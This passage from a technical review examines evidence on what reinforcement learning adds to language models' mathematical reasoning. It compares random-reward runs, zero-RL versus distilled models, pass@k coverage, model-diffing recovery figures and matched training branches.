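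The second explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Alibaba had filtered its pretraining data against MATH, but treated a text as contaminated only if a sequence of 13 tokens matched and the overall overlap was high. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the RL experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed about the same or improved slightly and erratically, which the paper attributes to the model learning the answer format.

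*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, that the gains from random rewards depend on the model's strength. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. The paper argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative test so far in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, because they applied both correct and random rewards to checkpoints from throughout OLMo 2's base training, using synthetic arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens), accuracy before RL was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy before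 RL was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

The eight runs behind that last average split into two groups. Four finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have ended close to where they started. The effect also appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

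A second experiment tested the explanation based on model strength. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on saved answers with random rewards attached. With answers written by the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-trained checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. With answers written by the mid-trained checkpoint, they gained an average of 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. In each comparison, both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the mid-trained checkpoint's larger gains must come from a difference in the weights rather than in the quality of the answers.

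The researchers also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, training with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show how much this training usually helps. But neither the random tokens nor the random rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the checkpoint, and training made the model use it more reliably.

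These results show that contamination isn't a complete explanation, since the test problems were newly generated. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B improved when trained on incorrect rewards and took this as strong initial evidence of contamination, an inference these results weaken. When that paper tested whether Qwen3-8B could complete benchmark problems from memory, the effect of RL was weaker than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A gain from meaningless rewards is a reason to check for contamination, but it doesn't prove it.

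The same paper found no such gain in OLMo 2. The effect varied so much between neighbouring checkpoints in Mao and colleagues' experiments that a null result at one checkpoint doesn't mean the whole model family would show no effect.

The training prompts matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on two sets of prompts. The model improved at maths after training on 100 maths problems, but after training on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. The sets differ in size and subject, so the cause could be repetition of the same few problems, their subject, or both.

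Even the narrow set harmed Olmo 3. After random-reward training on 100 maths problems, its SFT checkpoint's GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores for general knowledge and instruction-following dropped by only 2 or 3 points. Clay and colleagues think that narrow training strengthens whatever a model already tends to do on those problems, which helps if the tendency is usually correct and hurts otherwise. This would also explain why Qwen's gains mostly vanished on the 2025 AIME, where its most likely answers are usually wrong. The AIME result is therefore consistent with either contamination or the strengthening of existing tendencies.

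### Controls for a zero-RL run

A random-reward run uses the same base model, questions and number of updates as the real run, but assigns rewards at random instead of checking the answers. Subtracting its gain from the real run's gives the part that depended on correct feedback. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the total. Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on the same benchmark is hard to interpret, because the same base model gained 21.4 points from random rewards in another study.

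Subtracting the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain measures the value of correct feedback rather than the effect of RL, because the random-reward run is also RL and its gains are real changes in the model's behaviour. If random rewards lower the score, as they did for Olmo 3, the difference is larger than the observed gain from correct rewards. Researchers should therefore report both gains and the difference, and average over several seeds, since Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs differed by tens of points.

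A format-only run rewards the model for using the right tags or answer box, whether or not the answer is correct. This control is particularly relevant to R1-Zero, because format was part of its reward. When every answer in a group has the right format, the group provides no training signal, so a format-only run should level off early, and any later gain in the full run must come from something other than the format reward.

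The baseline also needs a good prompt. Small models can be very sensitive to prompt design. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried three prompts on Qwen2.5-3B and found that the question alone worked best. If the base model is unfamiliar with the template, part of the measured gain may come from learning the format, as may have happened with R1-Zero's tags. Ettinger and colleagues warn that a better prompt can improve scores by more than RL does.

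Published scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest how much test conditions can affect a result. Yang and colleagues report 55.4 on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 on the 500-problem subset with their own setup. Sampling 500 problems gives a standard error of only about 2 points, so the difference in setup probably explains much of the 8.9-point gap.

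An invented example shows how the controls divide up a gain:

| Condition | Score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model in the training template | 40 | |
| Base model with its best prompt | 55 | +15 |
| After format-only RL | 58 | +3 |
| After RL with accuracy and format rewards | 70 | +12 |

A paper that reported only the first and last rows would attribute a 30-point gain to RL. A good prompt alone would have produced half of that gain, and rewarding correct answers added 12 points. For a fair comparison, researchers should choose the best prompt on separate questions and give the trained models the same choice of prompts.

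These controls do not test whether a result holds for other base models. Testing that requires repeating the run on several model families, ideally including one with public training data. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its base model's scores do not rise under random rewards, as Clay and colleagues note. Researchers should also record how much mid-training each base model has had, since 5 billion tokens of it were enough to substantially change OLMo 2's response to random rewards.

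### What zero-RL cannot show

Even a fully controlled zero-RL experiment measures only the effect of applying RL directly to a base model. Most released reasoning models went through SFT first, and RL's effect can be very different after SFT, as in the two-by-two calculation from DeepSeek's checkpoints.

Clay and colleagues produced a more controlled example by training models to write a particular film quotation. They ran the same RL on each original model and on a copy that they had first fine-tuned on a mixture of quotations, a fifth of which were the target. The reward required the complete quotation. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained it:

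| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | Fine-tuned, before RL | Fine-tuned, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

Qwen3-8B never wrote the quotation during zero-RL, so it never received a reward for it. After SFT, the same RL raised the quotation rate by 57.2 points. For Qwen2-7B, SFT instead reduced the gain from RL. The original model already wrote the quotation often enough for RL to add 96.4 points, but RL added only 70.8 points after SFT, which had left less room to improve. A group of eight answers would include at least one success about 25% of the time for the original Qwen2-7B, but only about 4% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B.

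A more detailed reward can overcome a low starting success rate. On one AIME problem, RL with a right-or-wrong reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave credit for each of five steps in a known solution, the rate reached 92.2%. This is evidence that RL can do more than strengthen answers the model already gives fairly often. But the researchers trained and tested on that single problem, and the reward contained an outline of the solution.

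Earlier training can also affect how well a model withstands a bad reward. Clay and colleagues trained Olmo 3's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts. Next-token predictions became less certain in all three, but this took longer in the SFT checkpoint than in the base, and longest in the DPO checkpoint. A zero-RL run on the base would have shown this damage without revealing that SFT and DPO delay it.

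## Comparing zero-RL models with distilled models of the same size or base

A zero-RL run shows how RL changed one base model, but other training on long reasoning might have changed it in the same way. To check, researchers train one copy of the base by RL and fine-tune another on a reasoning model's answers. If B, Z and D are the scores of the base, the zero-RL model and the distilled model, then Z − B is the effect of RL, D − B is the effect of distillation, and D − Z is the difference between the two effects. B cancels out of D − Z, which helps because base models are very sensitive to the prompt.

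DeepSeek trained both a zero-RL model and a distilled model from Qwen2.5-32B. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the zero-RL model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME and the distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 72.6%, a difference of almost eight of the test's 30 problems. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from learning from a strong teacher than from their own RL. This is useful to developers but reveals less about the effect of RL, because RL on a model about twenty times larger had shaped the distilled model's training text.

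### Five models from Qwen2.5-32B

The distilled model in DeepSeek's pair learned from about 800,000 examples. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, showed that far fewer are enough. They had R1 answer each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on all the answers, of which 85.4% were correct. They compared the fine-tuned model with three zero-RL models that other groups had trained from the same base on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

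| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@8 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 16.8 | 46.9 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 70.1 |
| SimpleRL-32B (RL) | 27.3 | 48.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 89.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (RL) | 41.9 | 65.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 90.7 |
| DAPO-32B (RL) | 50.6 | 71.3 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| Distilled on 920 answers | 61.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 93.8 |

The distilled model did best on every test, but the three zero-RL models differ from one another by up to 23.3 points on the 2024 AIME, nearly as much as the two models in DeepSeek's pair. RL would therefore appear to do little for competition problems in a study that used only SimpleRL-32B, but to triple the score in one that used only DAPO-32B. DAPO-32B also scored slightly below the base on MATH500. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because every answer in its training set was an integer,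 and they show it converting a correct-looking fraction into an integer. If so, the lower score is an effect of that dataset and not a general effect of RL on mathematical ability.

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much each model had to learn from. An RL problem yields one verdict per sampled answer, whereas an R1 answer gives the student model a target for every token, often thousands of them. The figure of 920 also excludes the training that made R1 able to write those answers. The source of the distillation data seems to matter more than its quantity, since DeepSeek used about 875 times as many examples and its distilled model scored only 11.4 points higher on the 2024 AIME, although the test settings differed.

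Hu and colleagues also found that the distilled model often used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. These words were nearly absent from DAPO-32B's answers, which resembled the base model's step-by-step style. To test whether the words mattered, they prevented the distilled model from writing them. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.2 to 50.3, losing about a quarter of its gain over the base model. The model sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts and changes of approach, so the ban did not fully remove the behaviour. However, banning a model's usual words can disrupt its reasoning in other ways, so the 10.9-point drop could overstate the words' contribution.

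### Whether distillation widens coverage and RL does not

Researchers use pass@k at large k to estimate a model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that of two models derived from it, the zero-RL model Oat-Zero and the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Oat-Zero was well ahead of the base on a single attempt, but the base overtook it as k grew. The distilled model stayed clearly above the base throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation adds new reasoning patterns, while RL only makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it already had.

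An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the easier problem 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. RL raises the solve rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers it on the harder one to 0.1%.

| | Base | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The RL model does far better than the base with one attempt and far worse with 256, because almost all of the loss is on a problem that the base rarely solved. A user who samples one answer would not notice the loss.

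On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. The zero-RL model trained from it solved 19, all of them among the base's 23. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model can guess some of them correctly in that many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the responses that reached the correct answer on the hardest remaining problems. The base had at least one valid solution for five of six of these problems, and the RL model for four of six. Guessing explains some of the problems each model solved, but apparently not the difference between the models.

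Their own training runs give a more qualified picture than the general claim. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage had barely changed by step 150, by which point most of the gain in pass@1 had occurred. Coverage then fell by 4.4 points while pass@1 rose by 3.2. Runs with five other RL algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7 at pass@256, some above the base and some below. On MATH500, all six algorithms scored slightly above the base's 96.2, with GRPO measured at step 150, but GRPO had dropped to 95.4 by step 450. Loss of coverage therefore looks more like a result of long training than an immediate consequence of using RL. These are single runs, though, and differences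 of a point or less could be noise.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* had reported the opposite result, that zero-RL raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points, and took this as evidence that RL does more than rerank the base's answers. Yue and colleagues tested models released by that same project, so different training recipes can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of k may explain part of it. Both sides expect the RL model to be ahead at small k, and in Hu and colleagues' table, DAPO-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B are ahead of the base at pass@8. But SimpleRL-32B was within 2 points of the base even at pass@8, so the choice of k can't explain all of the disagreement.

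More recent work separates the problems a model gains from those it loses. The change in pass@256 is the share of problems that become solvable minus the share that stop being solvable, so a fall in the total is compatible with real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that RL did make some previously unsolved ones solvable, but losses elsewhere increasingly cancelled this out as training went on. The researchers then restricted training according to how many of eight sampled answers were right. Updates from problems with none right raised pass@256 above the base's on two difficult benchmarks, while updates from problems with more successes could lower it. (Plain GRPO learns nothing from eight failures, so those problems presumably produced some successes at another point in training.)

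*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base rarely solves. If the base solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing a correct one. The model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the right one, which makes the rare solution even rarer. This would produce the pattern in the two-problem example. It would also mean the loss comes from sampling too few answers on certain problems, which a better training recipe might avoid.

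The narrower view of RL still has support. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) argues that RL on final answers mostly improves finishing and reliability and rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. That is hard to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' MATH500 results at step 150, when GRPO had more than doubled pass@1 without lowering pass@256. But pass@256 did fall slightly with longer training, and scores this close to 100% leave little room to detect an early loss. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a conditional consensus that RL sharpens what the base model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence. That seems the best reading of the evidence. It also weakens the contrast with distillation, because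 the claim that RL cannot widen coverage rested on totals that hide the gains.

The distilled model's advantage in coverage looks more secure, but part of it may come from a longer token limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Oat-Zero cannot handle more than 4,096 tokens, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B can. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) note that the code released by Yue and colleagues capped all models at 4,096 tokens, although their paper gives a limit of 16,384. If the lower cap applied to the published curves, the distilled model lost its longest answers, and its true lead is larger. But part of that larger lead would come from having room for more reasoning rather than from knowing more ways to solve a problem.

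### Counting distinct solutions

Coverage measures only whether a model solved a problem at all, not how many ways it can solve it. Matsutani and colleagues tried to count these ways in base models and their zero-RL, distilled, and distilled-then-RL descendants at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled 256 answers to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2023 AMC. They measured the similarity of each pair of answers by how many short runs of characters the two shared, grouped answers above a similarity threshold, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect answers.

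RL greatly reduced the number of distinct incorrect answers, whether it started from the base model or a distilled one. It usually reduced the number of distinct correct answers too, which fits the loss of coverage at large k. Distillation increased the number of distinct correct answers but left many incorrect ones. The paper argues that this explains why developers put SFT before RL, since SFT adds correct solutions and RL then removes wrong ones. The pattern also appeared in programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, since RL increased its number of distinct correct answers.

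The increase under distillation is partly due to the distilled model producing more correct answers. A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time gives about 26 correct answers in 256 attempts, so it can't have more than about 26 distinct ones. A distilled model that solves it 60% of the time gives about 154, so it can have many more distinct ones. A fairer count would draw the same number of correct answers from each model. The decrease under RL is stronger evidence, because RL produced more correct answers and they still fell into fewer groups.

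The method also groups answers by wording. Two answers that use the same idea in different words can count as two solutions, and R1's conversational style gives a student many ways to word the same idea. Length may matter as well, since the distilled models could write up to 16,000 tokens and the Qwen2.5-Math models and their zero-RL descendants only 4,096. DeepSeek's distillation set has several answers per problem, which might itself increase variety. Matsutani and colleagues ruled out this explanation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a dataset with one answer per problem and finding the same pattern. They did not control for other differences between the RL and SFT data.

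In a second analysis, the researchers sorted the sentences from all the models into 2,000 clusters by meaning and treated each answer as a path from cluster to cluster. RL concentrated the paths on a few heavily used clusters, while distillation spread them out. Answers from the base model and its RL descendant passed through largely the same clusters with similar frequencies, but those from the base and its distilled descendant differed much more. By this measure, distillation changed the models' output more than RL did, which complicates any comparison of their internal mechanisms.

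### Rebuilding reasoning models from their bases

A model's output can't show whether it learned a new skill or began to use an old one at better moments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a method they call constructive model diffing. They try to rebuild the reasoning model from its base and a few simple components, then measure how much of the improvement the rebuilt model reproduces.

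The first step is to identify the kinds of sentence a reasoning model writes. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each sentence in its answers, about 430,000 sentences in total, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This small network represents each average as a combination of at most three learned features. They chose dictionaries of 5 to 15 features per model. A language model then named each feature from example sentences, giving categories such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". When they retrained one autoencoder with five different seeds, an average of 93% of the features matched between runs.

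In the second step, Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector for each category, which is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and found the positions where the base model's top prediction differed from the actual next token. They then adjusted each category's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations made the actual token more likely. A small additional network set the steering strength.

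The final step combines the two models in a hybrid. Both read the text so far, and if they prefer the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base, and the base chooses the token. The hybrid's score gives the recovery:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

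On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8, and the hybrid scored 81.8. The recovery is 20.7 / 34.7, or about 60%.

Venhoff and colleagues applied the method to nine pairs of models on three mathematics tests. Average recovery was about 76% for four zero-RL models, 11% for four distilled models, and 20% for QwQ-32B, which had SFT and then RL. The 11% matches the average over only GSM8K and MATH500; the average over all three tests is about 8.5%, so the error slightly understates the contrast between zero-RL and distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills its base already has, while distillation adds new ones.

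Control experiments on two of the zero-RL pairs support the claim that the components matter. Averaged over GSM8K and MATH500, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both pairs. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base. The researchers did not run these controls on a distilled pair.

They also argue that the hybrid can't simply be copying the reasoning model's answers, because it steers too few tokens, about 5% to 12% for the zero-RL pairs. But steering so few tokens doesn't rule out copying. Choosing among 15 categories at 120 positions in a 1,000-token answer could carry up to about 470 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. Such leakage is unlikely, since nobody trained the vectors to encode answers. Still, the hybrid relies on the full reasoning model at every token, so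 its success doesn't mean the base could reach the same score with a simple rule for when to use its skills.

### Why the 32-billion-parameter models are the best comparison

The averages of 76% and 11% are for models with different bases. At 1.5 billion parameters, the zero-RL model was trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining. On MATH500, the distilled model's base scored 66.5 before distillation, while the zero-RL model scored only 58.6 after training. The pair is size-matched, as the study describes it, but the different bases make it weak evidence about the effects of RL and distillation. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter distilled models have no zero-RL counterparts in the study.

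The three largest models all came from Qwen2.5-32B. They also finished with similar scores, so the gaps that the hybrids had to close were nearly equal:

| Model | Base, MATH500 | Hybrid, MATH500 | Reasoning model, MATH500 | Average recovery, three tests | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% | 23% |
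| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% | 23% |

Recovery is more than three times as high for the zero-RL model as for the other two. This contrast is smaller than the one in the headline figures but much easier to interpret. It still depends on one training run per recipe. The researchers trained three sets of vectors for each pair and kept the set that performed best on separate questions, and their small published error margins cover only sampling and grading.

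Venhoff and colleagues give a limit of 2,048 tokens for all models, which is hard to reconcile with their MATH500 result for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The model scored higher in their tests than the 90.7 that Hu and colleagues measured with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and its answers in Hu and colleagues' tests averaged 4,230 tokens. If the reasoning models had a higher limit than the hybrids, the recovery figures are too low, and by more for models that depend on longer answers.

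### From a contrast between models to a claim about reinforcement learning

Even when both models have 32 billion parameters, they differ in much more than the training algorithm. The distilled model learned from a far larger teacher with its own pretraining, so it may have acquired facts and methods that Qwen2.5-32B lacked. Neither RL nor SFT could have supplied these from the model's own answers. The difference in recovery may therefore come from R1's text rather than from SFT as a method. The pass@k results and trajectory counts have the same weakness. All four studies used R1 or models distilled from its pipeline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different teachers.

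Style could also lower the distilled models' recovery. The steering vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, and many of the tokens where a base model and an R1 student differ may differ only in phrasing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", while the most common category for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B was "Performing Calculations", at 37%. A hybrid steered mostly toward restating the question would improve little, whether or not the distilled model had learned new ways to reason.

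The most serious problem is probably that the models may have moved different distances from their base. A handful of vectors can reproduce only a limited amount of change. If they can supply 10 units, they would recover 83% of a 12-unit change but only 25% of a 40-unit change, even if both changes were of the same kind. Low recovery would then mean that distillation had changed the model more, but it would be mistaken for evidence of a different kind of change.

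Some of the results fit this explanation. At 32 billion parameters, the hybrids for the distilled model and for QwQ-32B disagreed with the base, and so needed steering, about twice as often as the hybrid for the zero-RL model. Among the zero-RL models, recovery also tends to be lower for those that gained more over their base. On MATH500, recovery was 95% for the smallest model, which had gained 9 points, and between 50% and 60% for the two largest, which had gained 24 and 35 points.

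But distance may not explain the whole difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B started from similar MATH500 scores (63.4 and 61.1), finished at similar ones (97.0 and 95.8), and needed steering on about the same share of tokens (13% and 12%). Yet recovery was 18% for the distilled model and 60% for the zero-RL model. The comparison is imperfect because the bases differ in size and the share of steered tokens doesn't measure how large each disagreement was, but it is some evidence that the two models changed in different ways. Venhoff and colleagues allow that the lower recovery could instead reflect limits in how they train the vectors.

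The conclusion that RL teaches when to use existing skills applies at most to zero-RL on Qwen2.5 models with one recipe, and should not be extended to RL in general. QwQ-32B's last training stage was RL, yet its recovery was almost identical to the distilled model's. Its earlier SFT stage may have changed the skills that RL then built on, or RL may work differently after SFT than it does in zero-RL. Without the checkpoint between the two stages, we can't tell from the hybrid which explanation is right.

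A more direct test would be to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on correct answers from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and repeat the diffing. The student would have the same base as its teacher and learn from text in the same style, with no larger model involved. If recovery stayed near 68%, R1's text would be the likely cause of the low figure for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If recovery fell to about 20% and the student had moved no further from the base than its teacher, the case for a real difference between the algorithms would be much stronger.

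## Training matched branches from the same checkpoint

The zero-RL and distilled models in the previous section differ in several ways at once. An experimenter who can train models can remove most of these differences by training copies of one checkpoint, called branches, on the same questions with the same compute, and changing a single ingredient between them. If two branches differ by more than run-to-run noise, the changed ingredient is the likely cause.

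A direct comparison of SFT with RL can't isolate the cause of a difference in scores because several things change at once. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared SFT on a 120-billion-parameter model's outputs with RL that used a 20-billion-parameter model as the judge. SFT lowered the MATH500 score from 87.6 to 83.6, while RL raised it to 89.6. The teacher's text, the model's training on its own answers and the reward could each explain the gap.

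### What each pair of branches isolates

More branches can separate these explanations:

| Branches to compare | Ingredient that differs |
|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers; SFT on the model's own correct answers | The teacher's content |
| SFT on own correct answers sampled once; the same, resampled as the model changes | On-policy data |
| SFT on resampled correct answers; RL with the true reward | Learning from wrong answers, and how much each answer counts |
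| RL with the true reward; RL with an uninformative reward | The information in the reward |
| RL after SFT; more SFT for as long as the RL stage lasted | The switch to RL, as opposed to extra training |

SFT on the model's own correct answers is an especially useful control because it involves no teacher but uses the same checker as RL. If this branch matches RL, RL's gain came from selecting good answers, which SFT can also learn from. A fair comparison with SFT on a teacher's answers requires limiting both branches to questions the model can sometimes solve, because otherwise the teacher's branch also learns from harder questions.

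*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained most of these branches from Qwen3-4B-Base. Each synthetic problem gives a range of integers and a series of steps, such as keeping the primes and counting them, and has one integer answer. All branches used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always picks its most likely next token. Results for the branches with own-answer SFT or the true reward are averages over three seeds, and the other two branches had one seed each.

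| Branch | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 67.3 |
| SFT on own correct answers, sampled once | 73 | 66.9 |
| SFT on own correct answers, resampled over three rounds | 73 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, true reward | 73 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, true reward | 100 | 78.8 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 100 | 63.7 |
| GRPO, random reward | 100 | 47.7 |

On the 73 questions, GRPO beat one-off SFT by 10.9 points, and resampling closed 3.2 points of that gap, or about 30%. The 3.2 figure is uncertain, since evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO also learned from wrong answers, refreshed its data 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate and more sampled answers, all of which may have contributed to the other 7.7 points.

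The branches also weighted hard questions differently. Own-answer SFT had little data from hard questions because the model rarely answers them correctly. In the 100-question set, the hardest third supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers used for SFT. GRPO sampled eight answers each time it drew a question, regardless of difficulty, and 85% of its gain with this set came from hard test problems. Limiting the number of SFT answers per question would show how much of GRPO's lead comes from this imbalance.

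The random reward lowered the score, as it had for Olmo 3, so GRPO's gain is 31.1 points over the random-reward branch but only 11.5 over the base model. The benefit of own-answer SFT also depends on how the model generates its test answers. With random sampling at test time, the one-off SFT branches scored between 51.2 and 54.4, about 10 points above the base model's 42.5, but better formatting could account for all of that gain, since the format-only branch scored 60.3.

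"The same compute" can also mean several things. On the 100-question set, both methods sampled 19,200 answers, but SFT then made 1,992 updates on 15.9 million tokens, while GRPO made 300 updates on 23.0 million. No budget would equalise all of these, so researchers should report each one. Using identical hyperparameters can also be unfair, because a setting that works well for one method can work badly for the other. For one-off SFT, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs on each set of questions, but used an existing recipe for GRPO without tuning it. GRPO's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to poor tuning of SFT.

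### Branches with and without an earlier stage

Branches can also test how stages combine. *SRFT* includes the outcome missing from DeepSeek's results, RL followed by SFT. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five ways and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |

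RL added 15.4 points when applied to the base model but only 5.2 after SFT, so the interaction was −10.2 points. SFT added 13.3 points to the base model but lowered the score by 12.0 points when applied after RL. Penalizing drift during SFT after RL raised the final score only from 37.4 to 38.3. The 12.0-point loss may come from the order of the stages or from the SFT data, which other models had written. Fine-tuning the RL model on its own correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

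Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with synthetic tasks about diagnosing faults in AI training jobs. On unfamiliar variants of the tasks, the starting model scored 34.0, RL alone 37.0, SFT alone 85.5, and SFT followed by RL 85.8. The model trained with both scored 51.8 points higher than the starting model, and the RL stage contributed 0.3 of those points.

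The RL stage lasted only 60 steps and provided little training signal. After SFT, the model tended to make the same mistakes on every attempt. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully solved, three attempts received identical scores, and a GRPO group with identical scores provides no signal. On the task types chosen in advance, RL improved the score by 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. That interval comes from resampling tasks within a single training seed, so it doesn't measure variation between runs, which could easily account for the gain.

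The experiment had no branch that continued SFT in place of RL. On the hard tasks, the score was 78.5 after one epoch of SFT in a pilot and 82.8 after two epochs in the main study. RL then added only 0.2. A third epoch of SFT might have added more than RL did, or it might have caused overfitting.

### Why RL usually moves a model less

Matched branches also show how far each kind of training moves a model. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of two models:

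KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) × ln[P(z)/Q(z)]

The sum covers every possible token z, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order matters, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct separately with GRPO and with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, using the same school-level mathematics questions. They saved 20 checkpoints per method and measured each one's divergence from the starting model on MATH-500. Divergence rose steeply early in SFT and then levelled off, while under GRPO it grew slowly and levelled off much lower. Both methods made their largest changes to the attention mechanism's query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses. SFT made larger changes overall, especially in the middle layers' feed-forward blocks, which earlier research had linked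 to factual recall. SFT also raised MATH-500 scores more than GRPO did and lowered scores more on most tests of knowledge.

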